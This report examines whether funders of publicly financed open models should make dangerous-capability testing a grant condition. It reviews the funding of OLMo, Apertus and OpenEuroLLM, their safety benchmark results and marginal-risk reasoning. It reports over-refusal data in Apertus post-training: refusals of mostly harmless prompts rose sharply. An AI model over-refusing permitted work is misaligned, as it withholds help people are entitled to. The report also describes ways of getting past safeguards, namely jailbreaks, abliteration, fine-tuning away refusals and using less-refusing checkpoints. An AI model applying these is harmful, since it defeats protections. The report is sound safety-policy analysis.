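# Should Funders of Open AI Models Require Safety Testing as a Condition of the Grant?

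## Who pays for open AI models, and what is a grant condition?

Companies pay for most large AI models and sell access to them. Governments, research councils and philanthropies pay for a smaller group that anyone can download, including OLMo in the United States, Apertus in Switzerland and the OpenEuroLLM project's models in the European Union. Funders attach conditions to their money, as they do with most research, and some of those conditions concern safety. Little has been published on whether funders should also require developers to test models for dangerous abilities before release, but funders have long experience with similar requirements for data sharing and biological safety.

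A language model consists of a program and a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Apertus comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Training on text adjusts these numbers until the model produces useful output. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. The developers of a fully open model also release the training data, code and training recipe, so that outsiders can inspect how the model was made or, with enough computers, train it again. For example, OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*, which announces the project's first model, lists the finished weights, intermediate versions, data, code, logs and evaluation results, all under a permissive licence. The data for the last phase of training was to follow.

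A developer cannot take back model weights after publishing them, because deleting the original file does not remove the copies. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers can filter requests, correct faults quickly or close accounts, but the developer of an open-weight model can do none of this to a copy on someone else's computer. Ibrahim (2026), in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, put the downloads of Apertus at more than four million after one year. One person may download a model many times, so this is not a count of users, but there are still far too many copies to track down.

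The same permanence is much of the attraction for a public funder. Imanol Schlag, who co-leads Apertus, argues for a Swiss model on the grounds that nobody can guarantee access to foreign AI, and Blick's *Apertus 2.0* gives the example of Anthropic blocking its model Claude in June 2026 over US export controls. Neither a foreign government nor the funders can switch off a copy of Apertus in that way, so the funders have the most influence before release. Afterwards they can do little beyond refusing the next grant.

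A dangerous capability test measures whether a model could materially help someone cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Evaluators might ask the model about the steps where would-be attackers usually get stuck, or have it try to break into a mock computer network. Open-weight models are harder to test because anyone who downloads one can train it further, or "fine-tune" it, to remove the refusals its developer trained into it. In a worst-case fine-tuning test, evaluators fine-tune the model themselves to bring out its harmful abilities, then measure those abilities.

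Whether to publish a model after a bad test result also depends on its marginal risk, which is the harm its release would add beyond what existing models and other sources make possible at the time. Suppose a new model correctly explains a hazardous laboratory procedure. Releasing it adds very little risk if several models on the same download site explain the procedure equally well, but may add a lot if none does.

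A grant condition is a duty, written into the award, that the recipient accepts in exchange for the money. It binds only those who take the money, whereas a law can apply to developers regardless of who funds them. The EU AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and it places extra duties on the developer of such a model. A funder, however, can apply a grant condition to a model of any size and can adopt it without new legislation.

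### The money behind OLMo, Apertus and OpenEuroLLM

OLMo is a family of text models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI*, Allen's company Vulcan funded the institute at first and his estate did so later. Ai2 (2025) announced in August of that year that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) would provide $75 million and the chip maker NVIDIA $77 million for a five-year project, Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI). Ai2 is to build fully open models for scientists that handle images and other data as well as text. NSF's share comes from its Mid-Scale Research Infrastructure program, which covers projects too big for an ordinary research grant and too small to be a national facility.

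Part of the $152 million is computing systems and software from NVIDIA rather than cash, GeekWire reported, and Ai2 expected to spend the funding mainly on computing power. OMAI is not solely a grant for OLMo, but the two overlap. By 2026, research under OMAI had led to upgrades of OLMo and its multimodal sister family, Molmo, according to GeekWire.

NSF committed only part of its share at the outset. *Research Infrastructure*, NSF's award record, lists an estimated total of $75 million for August 2025 to July 2030, of which $18.1 million, about 24 percent, is obligated, or legally committed.

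Ai2's main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation that grew out of Paul Allen's instructions. The Decoder reported that the fund prefers applied AI to costly work on frontier models, and that it is replacing annual funding with a process in which Ai2 has to submit proposals. It linked this shift to the departures of Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, and Hanna Hajishirzi, who led OLMo, both of whom left for Microsoft. A foundation that decides on each proposal has more chances to set conditions than one that renews a yearly budget, but it can't set conditions on open models if it stops funding them.

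In Switzerland the funder and the builder are nearly the same institution. The two federal technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released the model Apertus in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). EPFL's *Apertus* lists the model's main sources of support as more than 10 million GPU hours from CSCS and funding from the ETH Board, with contributions from partners such as the telecoms company Swisscom. A GPU hour is one hour's use of one graphics processor, the type of chip on which developers train models. CSCS's supercomputer, Alps, has a little over 10,000 of these chips, so 10 million hours is roughly six weeks of the entire machine.

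The ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland* reports that the board, which supervises both universities, allocated CHF 20 million for 2025 to 2028 to the Swiss AI Initiative, the research programme that produced Apertus. The initiative also works on models for fields such as health and climate, so the money and the GPU hours are not for Apertus alone. Apertus's developers released version 1.5 in July 2026 and are now training version 2.0 on Alps.

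OpenEuroLLM has the most conventional arrangement of the three and the most parties. Charles University in Prague coordinates 18 other participants, including universities, computing centres and companies, across nine countries. The Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform's *OpenEuroLLM*, an official project entry, puts the EU's contribution at €20.65 million. The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, which funds the adoption of digital technology. The total budget is €37.4 million, according to the European Commission's statement in AIwire's *OpenEuroLLM Awarded STEP Seal for Advancing Multilingual AI in Europe* (2025), so the EU grant covers about 55 percent.

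EuroHPC, the EU's shared supercomputing network, awards computing time through its own calls. The consortium trained Prelude 9B, which it released without safety filtering, on 1,024 GPUs of Leonardo, an Italian machine in that network. A European model can therefore depend on two awards, one of money and one of computing time, and either could include a testing requirement.

Larger public projects are coming. In June 2026 the European Commission chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build an open-source frontier model in all 24 official EU languages (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). Pala (2026) reported in *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model* that the competition called for more than 400 billion parameters, over forty times as many as Prelude 9B has.

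### Grants, cooperative agreements and contracts

How far a funder may direct the work depends on the legal form of the award. The US Federal Grant and Cooperative Agreement Act of 1977 distinguishes three forms. Under a contract, the government buys goods or services for its own use and can specify the product in detail, including the tests it must pass. Under a grant, the government supports someone else's work for a public purpose and expects little involvement in it. A cooperative agreement also supports work for a public purpose, but the agency expects to be substantially involved as the work proceeds.

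OMAI runs under two cooperative agreements. One, NSF's *Governing Cooperative Agreement*, is a one-dollar umbrella award with the same recipient, project leader and dates as the award that carries the money. Under a cooperative agreement, NSF expects to take some part in the project, so a review of test results before a model's release would fit better here than under an ordinary grant. OpenEuroLLM has a grant agreement, so the Commission would do best to put any testing duty into the text before the parties sign. The ETH Board gave money to institutions it already supervises, so it could probably impose a testing rule by instruction, with no award to amend.

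### Where a funder can set a requirement

The earliest place a funder can set a condition is the call for proposals, the document that invites applications. Every applicant then learns of the requirement before hiring staff or buying computing time, and can budget for it. Funders of open models already use calls to require openness. EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative* describes calls that distribute 10 to 20 million GPU hours a year on condition that teams "aim to create novel open science artifacts". In 2024 the European Commission offered up to €25 million for one open-source European foundation model that others, particularly small firms, could fine-tune, according to EuroAccess' *Making available a high performing open-source European foundation model for fine-tuning*.

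That was very probably the call behind OpenEuroLLM. The EU offered to pay 50 percent of costs, or 75 percent for small and medium-sized firms, and the project's 55 percent lies between the two. Ideal-ist dates the grant agreement under the call to 29 January 2025, five days before the Commission publicly celebrated the project. The connection is an inference from the programme, the sum and the dates. If it is correct, the funder decided how open the model would be about a year before the project began and well over a year before there was anything to test.

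NSF's selection criteria for OMAI, as for its other proposals, were intellectual merit and broader impacts, roughly a project's value to knowledge and its value to society (HigherGov reproduces the wording). A funder could also have reviewers score a testing plan. Scoring rewards a good plan, but a proposal with a weak one may still win on its other strengths unless the funder sets a minimum. Changing the criteria late in a call is awkward. When the Commission amended its 2024 call document eight days before the deadline, it stated that the topic conditions, eligibility rules and evaluation criteria were unchanged (DevelopmentAid, *Making available a high performing open-source European foundation model for fine-tuning*, 2024).

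A promise becomes a duty only when it is written into the award terms. There the funder can name the tests and decide whether the developer or an independent evaluator runs them. An independent evaluator is a tester that neither built the model nor depends on its builder for money or approval. The funder can also make testing an allowable cost, an expense its rules let the recipient charge to the grant. The lightest duty is an attestation, a signed statement by a researcher or institution that it has met a requirement.

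Award terms also have to account for mixed funding. Ai2 receives support from NSF, NVIDIA and Allen's foundation. If one of them set a condition, Ai2 could in principle avoid it by assigning a model to another funder's money. To prevent this, a funder has to define which models the condition covers, for instance every model that used any of its money or machines.

Funders that pay in stages keep some influence after the grant is signed. NSF's first obligation left about $56.9 million of the OMAI award uncommitted, and an agency in that position can withhold the next instalment until it receives test results. Swiss compute grants give the funder similar influence because they last only a year for large projects and six months for small ones, after which a team that wants more has to apply again. But training uses most of the budget, so the recipient may already have received most of the money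 by the time there is a finished model to test.

A release gate bars the developer from publishing the weights before completing a named step. If the developer only has to run the tests and send in the results, it still decides whether to publish. Requiring the funder's approval gives the funder a veto and a share of the blame if something goes wrong. The grant terms also need to define release, because developers may publish intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training, as the developers of both Prelude 9B and Apertus did. A late checkpoint may be nearly as capable as the final model.

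Little time is left to add a gate in the current round. Ai2 told GeekWire to expect OMAI's first major model about 18 months into the project, or around February 2027, and the Swiss team plans to publish Apertus 2.0 in the first quarter of 2027. Adding a gate for OMAI now would mean changing an agreement already in force, which ordinarily requires the recipient's consent.

The last stage is the final report, in which a funder can ask what tests the recipient ran and what they found. This costs little and gives the funder information for deciding on the next award, but it cannot keep any weights from circulating. The OMAI award, for example, ends in July 2030, more than three years after the date Ai2 gave for the first major model.

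## Do today's grants require safety testing, and what testing gets done?

Public descriptions of the funding for OLMo, Apertus and OpenEuroLLM contain no requirement to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release. These are summaries, though, and the signed agreements that contain the binding terms could include such a requirement. The developers' published results come mostly from tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests and avoids toxic language. OLMo's developers added a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. The Apertus team went further and gave a security company and two government bodies early access to versions of the model without its refusals.

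### Refusal tests and capability tests

HarmBench is the refusal test that appears repeatedly in the results. Evaluators send a model harmful requests in eight classes, including biological weapons, chemical weapons, cybercrime, harassment and copyright infringement, and judge whether it complies. The attack success rate is the share of requests that succeed, so a lower score is better. Evaluators may send the requests plainly or wrap them in a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals. HarmBench includes weapons questions, but it mainly measures how readily a model complies, so a model that supplies a useless recipe can score as badly as one that supplies a working recipe.

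Toxicity and bias tests are even less related to dangerous capability. RealToxicityPrompts gives the model the beginning of a text and measures how toxic its continuation is. ToxiGen, in the version the Apertus team used, checks whether a model can recognise implicitly toxic statements, and BBQ consists of questions that invite stereotyped answers. These tests matter for a public chatbot, but a model could do well on all of them and still be able to help someone make a weapon.

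The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) measures a model's knowledge with multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions come close to hazardous information but are not hazardous themselves. Each has four options, so guessing scores about 25 percent. A high score is only a warning sign, because a model that picks the right answers may still be unable to guide a novice through laboratory work.

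A model can come to refuse far more requests while keeping its hazardous knowledge. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the newest Apertus models, gives refusal rates and accuracy on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, at each stage of post-training, the phase in which developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. The refusal rates come from a set of prompts that resemble harmful requests but are mostly harmless. The 8-billion-parameter model refused 3.6 percent of them after the first stage and 81.5 percent after the last, while its WMDP accuracy went from about 52 to 53 percent. For the 70-billion-parameter model, refusals rose from 2.9 to 67.6 percent and WMDP accuracy from about 55 to 57 percent. Some of the prompts do deserve a refusal, so the increase in refusals is more informative than the rate at any one stage.

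The team also publishes the checkpoint from each of these stages for others to study. Someone who wants an Apertus model that refuses less can therefore agree to the acceptable-use policy and download an early checkpoint, and would not need to modify it. A grant condition that required refusal scores only for the final model would not cover these earlier checkpoints.

### OLMo

NSF chose OMAI on intellectual merit and broader impacts. A testing plan could count towards broader impacts, but neither criterion explicitly requires one. Ai2's *NSF OMAI*, the project's web page, lists the models released so far, the team and the scientific and technical advisory boards, but has nothing on safety testing. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026), a progress post from May, discusses evaluation in terms of having enough computing infrastructure to benchmark models as the research grows.

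NSF's public record of the award gives the sums and dates but does not include the cooperative agreement, which contains the project-specific terms. NSF may have asked for safety work in that agreement, or in the project plans that usually accompany an award of this size, so the omission of safety work from a web page is only weak evidence that NSF did not ask for it.

The OMAI page includes a family of coding agents from January 2026 that adapt to any software repository, and Ai2 wrote in May that it was continuing to invest in agents that plan, use tools and act on their own. A system that can navigate and change unfamiliar code is closer than a chatbot to one that could attack software. If NSF wanted to add a single dangerous capability test to this project, a cyber test would be the best choice.

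Ai2 announced its current flagship, Olmo 3, in November 2025 and updated it to Olmo 3.1 that December. According to the technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), the team tracked the model's average score during training on several safety tests carried over from earlier models, including DoAnythingNow, a collection of jailbreaks. Developers who watch a score during training may end up tuning the model to it. The team also ran four tests that it had kept out of development, chosen because other developers commonly report them: ToxiGen, BBQ, WMDP and StrongReject. In StrongReject, evaluators grade how specific and useful a model's answers to forbidden questions are.

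WMDP is the only one of the four that measures hazardous knowledge directly. The team rescaled its safety results so that higher is always better and 1 is perfect, which is awkward for WMDP. A model scores better by knowing less, so one that is weak at biology in general would look safer than a strong one. Xu and colleagues instead report plain accuracy and don't label higher or lower scores as better, because WMDP overlaps with general ability. Plain accuracy is more useful to a funder, who could compare it with the accuracy of models already available.

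They also ran the same tests on Olmo 3 7B, on their own models and on two widely used open-weight models from companies, which allows a direct comparison:

| Test (percent) | Olmo 3 7B | Apertus 1.5 8B | Apertus 1.5 70B | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, attack success (lower is better) | 21.0 | 26.5 | 29.1 | 1.6 | 39.2 |
| ToxiGen (higher is better) | 83.6 | 81.8 | 86.8 | 74.8 | 87.3 |
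| BBQ (higher is better) | 73.2 | 67.6 | 80.5 | 75.3 | 72.0 |
| WMDP accuracy (no better direction) | 49.8 | 53.5 | 56.7 | 45.8 | 57.1 |

The models comply with between 1.6 and 39.2 percent of harmful requests. Their WMDP scores are within about 11 points of one another, and each is roughly twice what guessing would achieve. The publicly funded models do not stand out in either row. The WMDP score is an average over biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so a model could be strong in one field and weak in the others without the score showing it.

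How often a model refuses harmful requests can depend heavily on the language. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a paper on safety training in many languages, gives HarmBench results for the larger Olmo 3.1 32B. The model complied with 0.2 percent of requests in English, 13.7 percent after translation and 11.9 percent when the researchers adapted the requests to local cultures. The English figure is hard to compare with the 21.0 percent in the table because the models differ and Xu and colleagues included jailbreaks.

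Outside researchers have also tested Ai2's Molmo 2. The test Xu and colleagues used again measures how willing a model is to give harmful answers, this time when evaluators use images to draw them out. The attack succeeded 25.1 percent of the time on the 8-billion-parameter Molmo 2, compared with 38.0 percent on the smaller Apertus 1.5 and 28.5 percent on the larger one.

Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* announces five small base models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. A base model has not been through post-training, so it has little or no refusal behaviour to measure. A funder who required "safety results" for such a model would have to ask for a test of knowledge or skill, or exempt the model because of its size.

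### Apertus

Xu and colleagues acknowledge a CSCS grant under the Swiss AI Initiative, whose funding calls require openness, but they do not reproduce the grant's terms. The Apertus team presents its safety testing as the project's own practice and checks its coverage against two outside lists of AI risks, one from the US standards agency NIST and one from the industry consortium MLCommons. The team also voluntarily publishes a document on transparency and copyright, based on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

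To keep dangerous information from users of the first Apertus, EPFL and its partners pointed to their handling of the training data rather than to refusals, which further training can undo. They had honoured website owners' opt-outs and filtered out personal information and toxic text, but none of the filters targets weapons knowledge. They ruled jailbreak resistance out of scope and left it to whoever runs the model as a service.

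The scores fit that choice. The 70-billion-parameter version complied with 10.3 percent of plain HarmBench requests and 36.2 percent of those that used jailbreaks. The smaller version complied with 16.2 and 39.0 percent. The team also ran BBQ, ToxiGen, RealToxicityPrompts and LinguaSafe, a safety test in twelve languages. All five benchmarks concern what a model will say and how it treats people.

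The first attempt to measure dangerous capability was manual testing. The team used a jailbroken model so that refusals wouldn't affect the test, and asked it how to make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons at home. The model produced fragments that included worrying ingredients and that a layperson might believe. The team judged that none was complete or specific enough to be more useful than other sources a person could find quickly.

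The team then tried the reverse, giving the model instructions that experts know to be dangerous and asking what would happen. In every language tested, the model gave generic warnings and did not identify any of the procedures as a possible weapon. The test was sensible because a user who cannot judge the chemistry would depend on the model to tell good instructions from bad ones. But the team published its conclusions without the number of attempts, a score or results from another model, so outsiders cannot tell how hard the team tried. It did not manually test the model's skill at cyberattacks.

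Version 1.5 turned these spot checks into a required review before release. The safety team now examines every release candidate by hand, and its lead recommends for or against release. One risk that is both likely and severe can block the model. The project set this requirement itself and makes the final decision, so its funders would learn little about how strict the review is unless they asked for the report. The team shares the report on request but keeps the detailed criteria private because it says they could help someone with bad intentions.

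For the tests that assume a malicious user, the reviewers use "abliterated" copies of the models alongside the normal ones. Abliteration relies on the finding that a model's tendency to refuse corresponds largely to one direction in its internal activity. Removing that direction from the weights produces a model that rarely refuses but otherwise works much as before. This is an easy way to imitate what a hostile downloader would do first. It is a weaker test than worst-case fine-tuning because it doesn't teach the model anything new, and a downloader with a collection of specialist documents could train the model to do things that abliteration would not reveal.

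The abliterated versions of Apertus 1.5 gave realistic-looking weapons recipes. In the cases the team examined, none had enough information to assemble a weapon at home without other help, and none went beyond what is available on the web. The comparison with the web is in effect a judgement about marginal risk. The tests covered English, German, French, Italian and Serbian, and the model refused less often in Serbian.

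The weapons test covers less than its name suggests. Xu and colleagues assumed an attacker of moderate skill working at home. They left out the production of biological weapons, because it needs specialised equipment, and of nuclear weapons, because the parts are so hard to obtain and assemble. They argue that such tests matter for frontier models but are not a primary concern for a medium-sized one, which may well be right about Apertus. However, the team marks the category for chemical, biological and nuclear risks as evaluated, even though the test omits topics with which many discussions of AI and weapons begin. A capable model could most help an attacker who has laboratory access but lacks expertise, and the home-attacker scenario excludes that person. WMDP includes biology questions, but the published score does not separate them from the rest.

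Outside testers also had access before the release. Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, a security company, examined the models' usefulness for cyberattacks. The Cyber-Defence Campus, part of the Swiss defence department, assessed overall risk. Spiez Laboratory, part of the Federal Office for Civil Protection, received access to evaluate the weapons risks. Of the three projects, this one comes closest to combining public funding with a government safety evaluation, because federal bodies examined a model that federal institutions had paid for and built. But Xu and colleagues describe the arrangement as early access that the project provided, and they do not call it a condition of the CSCS grant. They also publish no separate finding from Spiez, so a reader cannot tell whether its experts agreed with the team's conclusion on weapons.

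Orange Cyberdefense found that the models were of limited use for attacks, performed well below other common open-weight models, and were too unreliable at producing output in the fixed formats that automated tools need. The safety team saw no reason to block the release. The cyber result depends partly on Apertus 1.5 being unable to combine its step-by-step reasoning with software tools, which Xu and colleagues name among the first things to fix in the next generation. If Apertus 2.0 can use tools competently, the result for 1.5 will not carry over, and the team will need to test again.

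On HarmBench, the smaller Apertus 1.5 complied with only 1.3 percent of plain harmful requests, but with 31.5 percent of those that used human-written jailbreaks. Xu and colleagues rightly conclude that the main protection against misuse of Apertus is what the models cannot do. If so, the capability tests are the ones a funder should care about, and the manual review should get a larger share of the published detail.

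### OpenEuroLLM

OpenEuroLLM has the most explicit public statement on safety of the three projects. It aims to publish more evaluation results for the EU's official languages and others, including results on AI safety and conformity with the AI Act. It also describes its planned models as compliant with EU regulations.

This commits the consortium to producing more results. It does not name a test, a level a model must reach or a step to complete before publication, and "AI safety" could equally mean toxicity or weapons. Aligning with the AI Act would not by itself require dangerous capability tests for small models, because the Act's extra duties begin at the systemic-risk threshold. The consortium's grant agreement may be more specific, but the Commission does not routinely publish signed agreements, so the exact commitments are not public.

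OpenEuroLLM had little to test in its first year. Its March 2026 report, *First year progress and next steps*, describes computing infrastructure, training data and models of 2 billion parameters built to compare languages and mixtures of data. The evaluation work focused on running tests smoothly across several European supercomputers and understanding how well common benchmarks work in different languages. The report has no safety results. The consortium said it still needed to secure more computing power for the final models, and safety evaluation would have to compete for that computing power.

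Its first full model, Prelude 9B, followed later in the year without safety filtering. That is a defensible choice for a model that others will adapt. But it makes a refusal score of little use for evaluating Prelude, as with Ai2's smallest base models. A test of hazardous knowledge or skill would be more informative.

The consortium's plan to evaluate safety in every official EU language would still fill a gap. LinguaSafe, the multilingual test that EPFL and its partners ran on the first Apertus, covers twelve languages, of which only English, Czech and Hungarian are official in the EU. The Olmo results, where compliance rose from 0.2 to 13.7 percent after translation, suggest that good behaviour in English doesn't reliably carry over to other languages. The gap matters most for people who use a model as its developers released it, because someone who downloads it to do harm can remove the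 refusals in any language and translate the answers afterwards.

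## Are publicly funded open models capable enough to be dangerous?

Today's publicly funded general-purpose models are probably not capable enough to be dangerous. Olmo 3.1 and Apertus score far below the best open-weight models from companies, and anyone planning an attack can download one of those instead. This may not hold for the larger models that public funders have already agreed to pay for. It also doesn't settle the question for biology or chemistry models, where a small model can be among the best of its kind.

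### The marginal-risk argument

The marginal risk of releasing a model depends on how it compares with the best alternative at the difficult step where an attacker needs help. Suppose the best model he can already download gets that step right 30 percent of the time. A new public model that gets it right 10 percent of the time is useless to him, while one that gets it right 35 percent of the time raises his chance of success at that step by about five points. A worrying test result therefore means little until someone has run the same test on the alternatives.

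Models should be compared on specific hazardous tasks, because a model that is worse on average may still be better at one of them, particularly if its developers trained it on unusual data. The comparison should also be limited to models the attacker can run. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs a server full of specialised chips, while an 8-billion-parameter model runs on a good laptop. For someone who wants to work offline and leave no trail with a cloud provider, the relevant comparison is with the best small model.

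A common objection is that every developer can argue that its release adds little risk, yet the total risk still grows if each model is slightly better than the last. This is a good objection to releases at the top of the open-weight rankings, which raise the level of capability available to everyone, but a weak one to releases well below the top. Stronger models than these are already available, and they will remain so because nobody can recall their weights.

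### The gap between public and leading open models

The company Artificial Analysis runs the same tests on hundreds of AI models and combines the results into an Intelligence Index. The November 2026 version has nine tests, mostly of coding, office work and scientific reasoning. None measures danger directly, but a model that can't finish a long task in a computer terminal is unlikely to be much use for hacking.

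Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index* ranks Olmo 3.1 and Apertus 70B joint first but has no current intelligence score for either. Their latest comparison with the leading models is therefore from April 2026 and uses an earlier version of the index.

| Date and version | Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026, earlier version | Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 54 |
| April 2026, earlier version | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 52 |
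| April 2026, earlier version | Olmo 3.1 32B Think | Ai2 | 14 |
| April 2026, earlier version | Apertus 70B (first release) | Swiss AI Initiative | 7.7 |
| November 2026, version 5.0.1 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 46 |
| November 2026, version 5.0.1 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 33 |
| November 2026, version 5.0.1 | GLM-5.3 | Z AI | 32 |
| November 2026, version 5.0.1 | Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba | 20 |
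| November 2026, version 5.0.1 | K2 Horizon 375B | Institute of Foundation Models | 18 |

The April scores for the two leaders come from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), and the November ones from its *Vergleich von Modellen mit offenen Gewichten*. The two public models' scores are second-hand, from CloudPrice's *Apertus 70B Instruct* and a LabIndex entry on *Olmo 3*. Neither site names the version of the test suite, though the tests CloudPrice lists appear to match the version in use that April.

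Scores from different versions can't be compared. K2 Horizon scored 31 in early September, according to Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B*, and 18 in November. Opper's *Olmo 3.1 32B Think* gives that model 7.1 on a "previous version", half its score in the table.

In the April figures, Olmo 3.1 scored about a quarter as high as the leading open-weight model, and Apertus about a seventh as high. The exact ratios mean little on an index like this, but no plausible correction would close the gap. The leading open-weight models are close to the best closed ones. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a tracker on a personal website, estimates that they have recently been about two to three and a half months behind, down from almost ten months in December 2024.

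The leading models have changed since April. In August, Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) called Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max the most powerful open-weight models yet, and by November Kimi K3.1 Pro had replaced K3 at the top of the index. Ai2's newest language models, the Olmicro family, are far smaller than Olmo 3.1. Apertus 1.5 beats the first Apertus on nearly every benchmark, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models still trail open-weight ones. In EPFL's announcement of version 1.5, Schlag said Apertus was "not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

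An attacker with modest hardware also has better options. Qwen3.8 27B is slightly smaller than Olmo 3.1 32B, so someone who could run Olmo 3.1 at home could probably run it as well. In November, Qwen3.8 27B outscored K2 Horizon, a much larger model.

K2 Horizon shows that a fully open model doesn't have to rank at the bottom. The Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi released it in September with its weights, training data, code and intermediate checkpoints, as part of the UAE's push to become a global AI hub, according to CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*. In November, its score was more than half that of GLM-5.3. A government that wanted a fully open model could evidently get much closer to the leaders than Olmo or Apertus has.

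The individual test scores are more informative than the average. Opper lists Olmo 3.1 at 59 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. According to Artificial Analysis, experts with doctorates get 65 percent on those questions, and skilled non-experts get 34 percent even with web access. Yet Olmo 3.1 scored zero on Terminal-Bench Hard, in which a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer. Trouble with the test's format may partly explain the zero, but a model with that trouble would also struggle to run attack tools. Olmo 3.1 can therefore answer difficult science questions but is bad at hacking.

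The gap is much smaller for hazardous knowledge. On the WMDP benchmark, the Apertus 1.5 models scored about as high as companies' models of similar size, or higher. Developers train on much the same scientific text, so their models can supply similar facts and differ more in how well they can use them. An attacker who only needs facts would find Apertus about as helpful as a company's model of the same size. Releasing Apertus still gives that attacker little extra help, because the company's model is already available.

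### How close Apertus comes to the compute threshold

A funder without test results could decide which models deserve attention by comparing their training compute with the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on another family of language models, gives the formula that EU guidance suggests for estimating training compute, which is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. For each token, the model uses every parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of six.

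The first Apertus 70B had 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

That is 63 percent of the threshold. EPFL and its partners made a more detailed estimate of 6.74 × 10^24, or 67 percent. The simple formula leaves out some of the model's arithmetic, which may explain the difference.

For version 1.5, the team trained the 70-billion-parameter model on about 2 trillion more tokens. The formula then gives 7.1 × 10^24, or 71 percent of 10^25. Olmo 3 32B, trained on at least 5.5 trillion tokens, comes to about 11 percent.

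These figures cover only the main training run. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) explains that the total under the Act also includes fine-tuning and synthetic data generation before deployment. Apertus 1.5 is unlikely to cross the threshold this way, because it would need almost 3 × 10^24 more operations and its post-training is modest. For other models, the later stages can use a lot of compute. In the biggest Thomson model, continued training and one stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, account for 85 percent of the compute counted in the report.

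Another way to estimate compute is to multiply the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and utilisation, which is the share of peak speed they reach. For the biggest Thomson model, using measured utilisation gave a total 2.2 times as high as assuming 30 percent. A model at 71 percent of the threshold by one method could therefore be over it by another.

Compute is also a poor guide to ability. Many newer models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters work on each token, and the formula counts only the active ones. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which came second among open-weight models in November, has 552 billion parameters but 16 billion active ones. If it had trained on the same 15 trillion tokens as Apertus, its compute would be 1.4 × 10^24 operations, less than a quarter of the Apertus figure. DeepSeek may well have used more tokens, but *Training Compute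 Thresholds* (2024) is still right to call training compute "only a very crude proxy for risk".

The threshold of 10^25 operations may matter more for the EU's planned frontier model. If all of its 400 billion or more parameters were active, it would reach the threshold after training on at most about 4.2 trillion tokens, fewer than Ai2 used for Olmo 3. With 40 billion active parameters, the number in GLM-5.3, it could train on about 42 trillion tokens before reaching it. Whether the model crosses the threshold will therefore depend more on how many parameters are active than on the total.

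### Do language models help novices in the laboratory?

A high score on biology questions doesn't show that a model can help someone do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of whether models can. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet plus the strongest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (77 people). The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

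For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a virus common in gene therapy. Participants had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones and could try each task as often as they liked.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference well within chance. More people succeeded at growing cells with AI (68.8 percent) than without it (55.3 percent), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. In a pooled analysis of all the tasks, AI made success an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62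 times.

That range runs from a slight hindrance to a considerable benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent, but the actual rates were so low that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The group with AI was also further along at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The headline result is therefore not proof that the models were useless.

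The participants struggled partly because the models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Later models may make fewer such errors, and Hong and colleagues point to newer systems with specialised training in biology that already analyse sequences better. Users may also get better at using the models, since 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. Lack of manual skill is harder to overcome. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that novices learned some techniques better by watching than by reading.

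For these reasons, Hong and colleagues caution against using the result as an estimate of the worst case. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and equipment, which an attacker would have to obtain. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models, so it is unknown how much the best current models would help a novice.

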